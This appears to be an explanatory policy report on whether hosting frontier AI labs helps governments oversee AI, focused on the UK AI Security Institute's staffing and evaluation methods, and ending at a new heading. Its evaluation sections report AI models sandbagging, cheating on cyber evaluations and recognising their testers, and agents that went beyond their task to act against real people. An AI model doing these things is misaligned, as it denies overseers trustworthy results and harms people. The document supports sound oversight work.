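# Do Domestic Frontier Labs Give a State the Expertise to Oversee AI?

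## What does a government need in order to oversee frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near that level. There are few such companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, while the risks affect every country. Since 2023, governments have written rules for these models and set up bodies to test them. That work needs people who know how such models are built and how they fail, and most of those people work for the labs. A country with a frontier lab may therefore seem better placed to oversee AI than a country without one.

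A ministry in a country outside those two might have to decide whether an imported model, just announced by an American company, is safe to use in hospitals and in running the power grid. The company's published test results look good, but the ministry still needs to know how often the model gets a drug dose wrong, whether an attacker could turn it against the grid's control software, and whether it will behave on a ward as it did in the company's tests. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, asks whether a ministry can evaluate a system independently of its supplier, and notes that a list of national assets does not show whether it can.

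The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that governments had to develop their own technical expertise, because most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and no outsider could verify the results. The paper announced the first AI safety institute, a type of government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

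Such a body is meant to supply state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions through staff, money, information and legal power. IFP, an American think tank, used the term this way in 2025 when it urged the US government to build state capacity to evaluate American and rival models. The essay *Radical Optionality* puts more weight on information. It recommends reporting duties for developers, powers to gather information, and protection for employees who tell the government about dangers.

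### Four inputs, none of which replaces another

To oversee frontier AI, the ministry needs expert staff, access to the model, computing power and legal authority. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) similarly record legal force separately from resources. They list public computing power and an experienced technical workforce among the things that change what a state can inspect, but warn that none of these conditions determines how good the regulation is.

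Expert staff are the requirement a government most easily overlooks, because a test run without them still produces a score. Suppose a ministry has the model, the computers to run it and a strong statute, and the model correctly answers 195 of the 200 dosing questions that ministry officials ask. An experienced evaluator would check whether the questions had appeared in the training data, whether the answers change when a nurse words the question differently, and what happens once the model can also read and edit patient records. An official who does not know to check these things will approve the model. Tran makes the general point that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them. Machine-learning engineers alone are not enough, because only a grid engineer, for example, will know which of a model's mistakes could black out a city. Prabhakar and colleagues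 include lawyers, auditors and subject specialists among the experts a state needs.

Evaluators need access to a model as well as skill. In June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on its index of model capability and noted that the model was unavailable at the time. Even a skilled team with plenty of hardware could not have queried it without an arrangement with the company. Access also comes in degrees. Black-box access only lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect the model's internal workings.

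Sometimes access is free and the obstacle is hardware. The French company Mistral announced Large 4 in October 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with enough computing power can download its trained parameters and run it. Only 49 billion of its trillion parameters are active at any one step, but the machine must keep all of them in memory. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte. An Nvidia H200, a processor common in AI data centres, holds 141 gigabytes, so the ministry would need at least eight to load one copy, and more to run thousands of tests in a reasonable time or to train the model further. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the ministry would pay for usage instead. Artificial Analysis put the cost of Claude Fable 5 at $3.25 per test task, so running 10,000 tasks once would cost $32,500. These are modest sums for a state. Prabhakar and colleagues count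 6,128 H200s in Japan's public ABCI 3.0 machine. Computing power for testing, as opposed to training, is probably the easiest of the four inputs to buy.

Even with everything else in place, the ministry needs legal authority to act on what its experts find. Suppose they report that the model will help an intruder take over grid equipment. If they work at an institute like Britain's, they can warn the company and their own ministers, but the British institute's founding paper stated that it would have no responsibility for release decisions. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Only 22 percent of the provisions they recorded were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The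 ministry can refuse to buy the model for public hospitals, but it needs a law to keep the model out of private clinics or to make the company repair it.

### How a domestic lab might help

California has put the case for hosting in official form. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, wrote that as home to many leading AI companies California has "both the capability and responsibility" to help keep the technology safe. The responsibility is a moral and political matter. The capability is a factual claim, and it rests on a causal chain:

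1. A lab locates in a country.
2. A pool of skilled workers forms around it.
3. Some of those workers move to government.
4. The state can then judge models better.

A domestic lab may not give the state the expertise it needs to oversee AI. The lab may recruit most of its staff from abroad and later send them home. It may pay so well that few leave for the civil service, and those who do may join an office without access to any model worth testing. Even a state that gains the expertise to judge AI well may be unable to act on its judgements.

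Hosting frontier labs might help a government oversee AI in four ways. The first and most obvious is the labour pool, since an engineer who is tired of commercial work can take a government job without moving country. The second is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and never fully write down, such as a sense for when a test score is too good to be true. The third is personal contacts, since an official who used to work at a lab can call a former colleague when a result makes no sense, and may get an answer the same day. The fourth is legal leverage, which doesn't require anyone to change jobs. The government of a lab's home jurisdiction, the country where the company is based, can give it binding orders.

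In early 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk and so bar it from the work of other defence contractors too. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, a March 2026 essay on what America's allies should do next, called this an attempt to derail or even destroy one of the country's foremost technology companies. The episode had little to do with testing models, but it showed how much pressure a home government can put on a lab. Leicht argues that other countries can gain some leverage if a lab's data centres, staff, stock-market listing or intellectual property lie within their borders, because breaking a contract then does the lab more harm. However, his argument is about keeping the supply of AI flowing, and securing that supply does not give a country the right to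 inspect the models.

A government may have a well-staffed oversight body for reasons unrelated to where the labs are. It may pay salaries close to the market rate, its immigration rules may let it hire foreigners quickly, or a prime minister may have cared about the subject and directed money towards it. A host country could have all of these advantages, and an observer would then credit the lab for staffing that resulted from them.

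Figures on where researchers live cast some doubt on the second step of the chain. The United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and by 80 percent in the last year alone. The American labs stayed throughout that time, so something other than their location must explain the fall. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, and Schwab and colleagues place both among the countries that host no frontier developer. These counts show that a large pool can form without a frontier lab's headquarters, but they do not refute the claim, because they include everyone who works on AI, and very few of those people have trained a frontier model. Causation may also run the other way, since companies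 open offices where researchers already live. The career histories of the people hired by institutes such as AISI are therefore better evidence than a count of labs per country.

### What it means to host a lab

A host country is one where a frontier lab has its headquarters or a major research site. The lab's parent company may be based elsewhere, which matters for some routes but not others. Skilled workers, their know-how and their contacts gather around a research site, whoever owns it. Legal leverage depends on where the lab has its headquarters and where its parent company is based. The table sorts six countries on this basis.

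| Country | Main companies | Headquarters in the country | Foreign parent company | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Yes | None | At the frontier |
| China | Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Yes | None | Some months behind |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Yes, of the subsidiary | Alphabet (US) | At the frontier |
| France | Mistral | Yes | None | Behind the best Chinese open-weight models |
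| Canada | Cohere | Yes | None | Far behind |
| Kenya | None | No | – | – |

The United States and China both host frontier labs in every sense, though China's are slightly behind. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Artificial Analysis's index with 53 points. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments that put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models, a field that Chinese companies lead, have lagged by an average of four months since January. The gap can be narrower. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader in results from Artificial Analysis (2026).

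Britain is hard to classify, but it is the most useful case because it has the engineers without the parent company. Comparing it with the United States can therefore help separate the contribution of people from that of jurisdiction. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does much of the work on Gemini, one of the strongest model families in the world, but its owner, Alphabet, is Californian. Leicht lists DeepMind among the American developers, and Schwab and colleagues count the United Kingdom as hosting no frontier developer. That is roughly right for legal leverage, although British law does bind the London office and its staff, but it is misleading for the labour pool.

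Whether France counts as having a frontier lab depends on how "frontier" is defined. Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Using estimates available in July 2026, they found Mistral and Cohere both below the threshold and called France and Canada boundary cases. Mistral has since released Large 4, so the French result needs rechecking. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 would have needed about 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and developers of open models have typically reported using tens of trillions. Later stages of training add to the total, but Mistral probably remains below the threshold.

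The evidence on capability points to a similar conclusion. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranked France third in the world on the strength of Large 4, but third is some way behind the leaders. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported in October that the model scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis often revises its index, so the distance from September's 53 is only approximate. France's position also rests on a single recent release. On the version of the index in use in late November, Artificial Analysis's *Mistral* page lists Large 4 at 26 points and the company's Medium 3.5 at 5.

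Cohere's best model, Command A+, scores 6 points on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* page. Cohere is a serious Canadian AI company that sells to businesses, but it is not a frontier lab. Its nationality is also about to become less clear. Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that Cohere agreed in September to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, and that the combined company will have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Regulators had yet to approve the deal.

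A company can also offer a strong product without being a frontier lab. Japan's Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra system performs at the level of Anthropic's Mythos model, but the system uses American labs' work as interchangeable infrastructure, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). If those labs withdrew their models, Japan would still have the expertise to combine models but none as strong to work with. Kenya has no frontier developer in any of these senses, yet it is drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found.

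## Which parts of testing a model call for people from frontier labs?

In a government evaluation, experience at a frontier lab helps most with getting the model to show everything it can do and with judging the developer's argument that the model is safe. For the other steps, a government mainly needs security specialists, biologists, software engineers and statisticians, and it can find them without a domestic frontier lab. Independent evaluators also have some of the skills found at frontier labs. METR, an American non-profit, measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. As a rough judgement, the seven steps of an evaluation compare as follows.

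| Step | Who has the skill | Value of lab experience |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Security and biology specialists in government | Low |
| Building the task | Security firms, government specialists, academic scientists | Low |
| Elicitation | Lab engineers, AISI, METR | High, though much of the method is now public |
| Running the tests at scale | Software and security engineers | Moderate |
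| Checking for changed behaviour under test | Apollo Research, AISI, academics, lab researchers | Moderate |
| Interpreting the score | Academics, METR, subject specialists | Low |
| Judging the developer's safety argument | Current and former lab staff | High |

### Choosing the risk and building the task

An evaluation starts from a specific way a model might cause harm. Evaluators trace the steps from something the model can do, such as writing attack code, to a result such as a blackout, and then decide which abilities along that path to test. This often requires highly sensitive information about particular attackers and their methods, as AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained in 2024. Intelligence agencies hold information of this kind that AI companies mostly lack, so a state has an advantage over a lab in this work, whether or not it hosts one. AISI's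 *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes working out cyber scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, and crime scenarios with the Home Office and the police.

Evaluators next build a task that stands in for the harm. AISI's best-known example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network in which the model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to reach a final objective. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the network as four subnets with about 20 machines and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Evaluators record how many steps the model completes and how often it reaches the end, which tells them whether it can plan and carry out a long attack without help. The task doesn't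 test whether the model could have broken in, and it reveals little about attacks on well-defended networks, because nobody is defending this one and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

Building such a network takes people who attack real ones for a living. AISI has thanked SpecterOps, a security firm, for its expertise in "designing and building" the simulated networks. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page that reprints the thanks, says the firm's scenarios come from attacks its staff have carried out for clients. AISI's earlier tests used public hacking puzzles, which Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) criticised as too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. Fixing these problems required more knowledge of corporate networks but no knowledge of how to train a language model.

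Biology tests are similar. To find out whether a model helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work, evaluators can compare people who use the model with people who have only internet search. The evaluators need biologists to choose a harmless substitute for the real task and researchers who know how to run experiments on people.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators rewrite the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks, get past its safeguards, or build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it keep trying. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models. Evaluators can also overestimate a model if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

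The Last Ones shows how a weak effort would mislead. A model's token budget is the amount of text it may read and write during an attempt, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI sets a cap of 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the five models examined on The Last Ones were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens. An office that gave these models only 2.5 million tokens would see them stall partway through, and might report that they could not carry out the attack. Money is rarely the reason for such a mistake, since a full run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

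In May 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July AISI added results for two Chinese open-weight models, which completed much less of the attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5. The number of attempts matters as well as their length. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 30 percent, a tester who tries once will miss the ability 70 percent of the time, and one who tries three times will miss it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

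Models have since beaten a much harder test, a network called Zero Energy that AISI spent five months creating with SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

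When a model succeeds every time, a tester with more skill at elicitation would learn little more. That skill matters more when a model can only just do a task, because a clumsy test then misses an ability that a good one finds. OpenAI's cooperation also mattered, because AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

McFadyen and colleagues got large gains in models' test scores from three simple techniques: a bigger token budget, automatic summaries of earlier work when the model's memory filled up, and permission to submit more than one answer. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that evaluators already ran with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. Allowing more than one answer raised scores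 by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where the researchers tried it. All five researchers worked at AISI, some of them also at Oxford or Harvard, and they have published the techniques for anyone to use.

A government team can also become very good at the more specialised work. In 2025 AISI said its software agent had the best results on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues describe their methods as a lower bound, and a lab can go further by retraining its own model for a task, which outsiders can do to a closed model only if the company lets them. Former lab staff probably help most by saving time. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for testing from 10 to 13 November, and an engineer who had recently tuned a similar model would waste less of those four days.

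### Running the tests

Twelve runs of Zero Energy at the median time would take more than a week if done one after another. To fit them into four days, testers have to run several copies of the network at once, record everything the model does and restart whatever crashes. Engineers at any large software company do comparable work. The work also became easier to copy in June 2026, when AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which other organisations can use as a plan for their own testing systems.

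Containing the model is harder. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that during a cyber evaluation, AI agents with internet access had gone well outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the fixes, which included tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of tests. The NCSC helped, and by the start of October AISI could resume most of its work. Containment mainly takes security skills. AISI counted the incident as one of several across the sector, which suggests that a background in AI is not enough to prevent such incidents.

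### Checking whether the model knew it was being tested

A model can spoil its own evaluation by recognising the test and deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or by cheating to get a score it has not earned. AISI's *Blog* summarises a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April, the institute placed an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified AISI by name.

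To catch cheating, someone has to read the record of what the model did, or build tools that help them read it. Sandbagging is harder to catch, because a model hiding an ability looks much like one that lacks it. Apollo Research and academic groups work on the problem, and in December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten detection methods. Lab researchers have one advantage, which is that they know what the model saw in training and so what it might recognise as a test. But the field is young, so a government that hired from a lab would get a capable researcher without a finished method.

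### What each kind of access allows a tester to conclude

If a model completes a network attack in testing, evaluators with only black-box access know it can do so. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, the elicitation may have been poor, safeguards may have blocked the attempt, or the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Evaluators can rule out some of these explanations by trying harder, but not all of them from the outputs alone.

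With white-box access, testers can train a probe, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activity for patterns associated with deception. They can also retrain the model on a few examples of a task. If its score then jumps, it probably had the ability already. Neither method proves that a model is safe, since a probe may have learned the wrong pattern and retraining may have taught the model something new. AISI planned to compare white-box and black-box methods because it expected each to work better in some situations. It also named a middle category, grey-box access. One example is a service that lets outsiders retrain a model without seeing its parameters, and the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards arguably counts as another.

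Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They also argued that auditors need information about how the developer built the model, such as its training methods and data. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, says that researchers at Britain's AISI do not receive information about how companies train the top models. Limited access restricts what a former lab employee can contribute. An expert on the internal workings of models can do little if the government can only send prompts, and knowing which training records to request helps only if the company provides them.

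### Interpreting the score

A model's score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so AISI timed human experts on over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the strongest models now complete nearly all of those, so AISI can no longer say with much confidence how long a task these models can handle. An evaluator needs training in measurement to see this problem, and that training is more common in universities than in AI companies.

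*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for recording an evaluation's plan in advance and reporting its results. Its ten authors come from universities, research institutes and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. None lists a frontier lab as an employer. Evaluations also need subject specialists, because a statistician can say how reliably a model completes The Last Ones but not how many real companies have networks like it.

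### Judging the developer's safety argument

Developers increasingly present their own arguments that a model is safe. The most demanding form is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks in a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, said that structured safety documents should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

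Suppose a lab submits a document arguing that its monitoring system would catch a model that misbehaved during training. An engineer from the nuclear industry could check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Someone who had run such a system would also ask how many alerts the staff ignore in a busy week, and whether the model's rewards might have trained it to avoid the monitor. The answers may not be in the document. The need for people who know to ask such questions is the strongest case for hiring from the labs, and it is getting stronger. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Outsiders know less about that stage than any other.

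Testers can also learn some of this without having worked for a frontier company. AISI's staff have tested these companies' internal monitoring systems and seen how they fail, but only because the companies gave them access.

### How long insider knowledge lasts

A government can learn a great deal from published papers and open-weight models. Its staff can download a strong model, retrain it, examine its internal activity and practise elicitation for as long as they like. Evaluators are also writing down more of what they know. In July 2026, an international network of ten government testing bodies, including Kenya's, completed its first guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

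Outsiders cannot easily learn what the labs leave out of their papers. This probably includes the training runs that failed, the choice of data and rewards, the checks that staff skip when a release is late, and who in the company can answer a given question. Someone who downloads a finished model learns almost none of this.

No one seems to have directly measured how fast this knowledge goes stale, but the pace of progress gives some idea. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year, so an engineer who left a lab twelve months ago has a badly outdated sense of what the best models can do. The knowledge also stops being exclusive. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months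 earlier. The engineer's new colleagues could therefore download a model roughly as good at hacking as the one the engineer had worked on within about half a year of its release.

Knowledge of how a lab operates should stay useful for longer than knowledge of its models. Companies replace their models several times a year, but the way they review releases and respond to deadlines is unlikely to change as quickly. A former employee might therefore be useful for elicitation for some months and for judging safety arguments for some years. If so, a government needs a regular supply of people who have recently left labs to help with elicitation, but it can rely on a few experienced people to judge safety arguments.

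### What the job advertisements ask for

Two recent recruitment notices, one British and one European, don't require experience at a frontier lab or list it as an advantage. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) covers about 40 enforcement posts for 2027. Its profile for technology specialists has ten variants, from machine learning and AI security to auditing and forecasting. The Commission would also value experience in EU policy, regulatory enforcement, auditing and law. AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* invites security experts and software engineers at every level of seniority.

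Two notices are too few to give a rate, and AISI's is a general invitation without detailed requirements. The Commission's list also includes skill in large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, which few people could have gained outside a large AI company. The people hired may also differ from those the notices invite to apply. The Star describes AISI's staff as coming from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The leader of its red team, which tests models' safeguards, is a Harvard-educated computer scientist who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

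## How did the United Kingdom staff its AI Security Institute?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff. The institute called them the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security in *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026. Because Google DeepMind is in the same city, AISI is a good test of whether a frontier lab supplies its host government with experts. DeepMind supplied one of the institute's most important scientists, but most of the senior staff whose careers are public came from government or universities. The state provided the money and the unusual hiring rules.

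### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the only one of the three companies based in London. Sunak recalled in an interview carried by The Star that the pace of progress had surprised even the company heads.

Sunak's government gave £100 million to a new Frontier AI Taskforce. BusinessCloud reported that within 11 weeks the taskforce had a seven-member advisory board and a first research director, Yarin Gal of Oxford, with David Krueger of Cambridge as a consultant. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, said it had also hired a team of AI researchers by then. Hundreds of people had applied. The board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and three national security officials, one of them the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals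 intelligence agency. No board member worked for a frontier lab at the time.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. It grew from dozens of staff to hundreds during one strategy official's two years there, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it employed about 250 people by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The June 2026 advertisement gave a total of about 200, with over 100 technical staff.

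The technical share therefore rose from 36 percent to about half in under a year, while the total seems to have fallen. The fall is less certain than the growth in technical staff, because the totals are rounded and AISI may have counted people on loan from other departments in one year but not the next. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026 probably covers only technical staff.

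The newest official figures come from the accounts of AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government has since abolished. DSIT (2026) reported in July that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. The department's research budget included £240 million for the institute over the four years from 2026-27, an average of £60 million a year. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists its funding as £66 million a year, so the budget is flat at best, and inflation will reduce what it can buy.

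### How the institute hires

The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", according to its *Careers* page. The allowance is ordinary pay and comes in the same payslip. This split lets the institute exceed normal civil service rates, but its pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary. The institute said in an advertisement for a research post that the job fell outside the government's pay framework for digital staff because it required deep expertise in frontier AI. Applicants had to show knowledge of how frontier models are designed and trained, which favours people who have worked at a lab.

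AISI also had to hire quickly. Its candidates were among the most sought-after people in their field, and they expected to start work about a week after applying. But the law normally requires the civil service to appoint people through fair and open competition, which takes time. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the regulator dealt with this.

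In 2024 AISI asked the Commission for help. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The science department argued that the work was urgent and that no other part of government had the skills. The Commission then tried "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people without a full competition. The jobs had to be of an agreed type, and every candidate had to pass technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly to the Commission, which raised the number of exceptions AISI could use. Other public bodies now have similar arrangements.

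Class approvals help explain how AISI grew after 2024, but they came too late to explain how it hired researchers in 2023. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills for a fixed period, so a department that relies on them has to keep recruiting. That may matter little for elicitation, where a lab engineer's knowledge goes out of date within months.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, and it sponsors visas, which makes a large difference in a field where so many experts are American, Chinese or Indian. For other posts it must follow the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. Security vetting still restricts recent arrivals, because the middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires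 ten. A researcher who arrives from California can immediately take a post that needs no vetting, but may have to wait years to work on the most sensitive material.

The institute's founders also gave it unusual freedom. Transformer reported that AISI's design freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and Hogarth compared it to "great startups within government" in an interview with the publication. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that friction with the rest of government had in many ways declined, because officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results.

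### How its pay compares with the labs'

AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The Star. That is generous for the civil service, and is in the upper half of the £100,000 to £162,500 range that AISI advertised for its own director.

The labs pay far more than AISI. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that a few earn hundreds of millions of dollars. At The Star's exchange rate, a $1 million package is about £744,000, five times AISI's top rate of £145,000 for ordinary staff. Even if AISI paid its pension contribution on the full £145,000, the total would be about £187,000, a quarter of the lab package.

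A bigger pay budget would help only a little. Paying 100 technical staff £744,000 each would cost about £74 million a year, more than the institute's entire budget. The institute could afford ten such packages, but each recipient would earn more than four times the director's maximum salary, which any minister would find hard to defend. AISI therefore has to recruit people who will accept a large pay cut, and The Star found that many of its staff had chosen what some called a "tour of duty" over multimillion-dollar offers.

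### Where the senior staff came from

The table covers eleven senior or founding figures whose previous work is on the public record. It lists only each person's employer or main occupation before joining, so it omits most of the work history of those with long careers.

| Person | Role at the institute or taskforce | Came from | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist | Google DeepMind | London |
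| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, now vice-chair | OpenAI | San Francisco |
| Yarin Gal | First research director | University of Oxford | Oxford |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford | Oxford |
| Xander Davies | Leader of the red team | Harvard University, as a student | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Prime minister's private office | London |
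| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, 2025–26 | GCHQ | Cheltenham |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Adviser to the government | London |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer since August 2026 | Science department | London |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Co-founder | Science department | London |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investment | London |

Of the eleven, one (9 percent) came from DeepMind, one from labs abroad, three (27 percent) from universities and five (45 percent) from government. The remaining one, Hogarth, was an investor. Some fit more than one group. De Zoete, for example, had also founded a start-up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

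Most people on this list are managers, such as the private secretary from Downing Street, who would not be expected to know how to train a model. Of the five people who led technical work, one came from DeepMind, one from OpenAI and three from universities. Leung's place in that group is debatable because she led OpenAI's governance team (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Her experience was probably more useful for understanding how a lab makes decisions than for elicitation.

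DeepMind's share of AISI's five technical leaders depends on how Summerfield is classified. AISI's About page credits him and Irving jointly with having led teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford, without specifying who led teams where. If Summerfield also counts as a DeepMind recruit, the share doubles to 40 percent.

### How much does DeepMind explain?

Irving's career is the best evidence that a domestic lab helps, because it includes every step that the argument for hosting predicts. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists his doctorate from Stanford and his earlier jobs at OpenAI and Google Brain, so his career had been mostly American. At DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on making advanced AI safe. DeepMind had probably brought him to London, and when the British government wanted a senior safety researcher, he could change employers without moving. At AISI he soon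 helped to start a team on safety cases, where experience at a lab seems to matter most.

DeepMind does not appear to have been the institute's main source of talent. Its former staff are not common among AISI's technical leaders, and the institute recruited abroad. Leung came from a company in San Francisco and Davies from Harvard, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described a team drawn from around the world. London matters in the table mostly as the seat of government. Six of the eleven people listed came from employers or careers based there, and only one of those six had worked at a lab.

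The timing also suggests that DeepMind's presence was not enough to give the state this expertise. The company has been in London since 2010, but for thirteen years the British government had no team able to test frontier models. Ministers had little reason to want one before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Once they did, they found researchers within weeks, and the first research director came from Oxford.

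These senior staff are a small sample and may not be representative of the other hundred or so technical staff, whom AISI describes only as having experience in industry, academic and nonprofit labs. Former DeepMind staff could make up a much larger share of the engineers in their twenties and thirties, who are less likely than a research director to move continents for a government job. DeepMind may also have helped AISI indirectly by drawing AI researchers to London who worked elsewhere before joining AISI, and a list of last employers would not show DeepMind's role.

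DeepMind works closely with the institute. In late 2025 the two announced a research partnership covering shared data and joint publications, which could pass on some of the lab's know-how without anyone changing jobs. But labs evidently did not need a London headquarters to cooperate. Beaumont reported closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Canada's Cohere in the same period, under agreements with the British government. DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all promised the taskforce access to their models in 2023.

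### Why Irving joined

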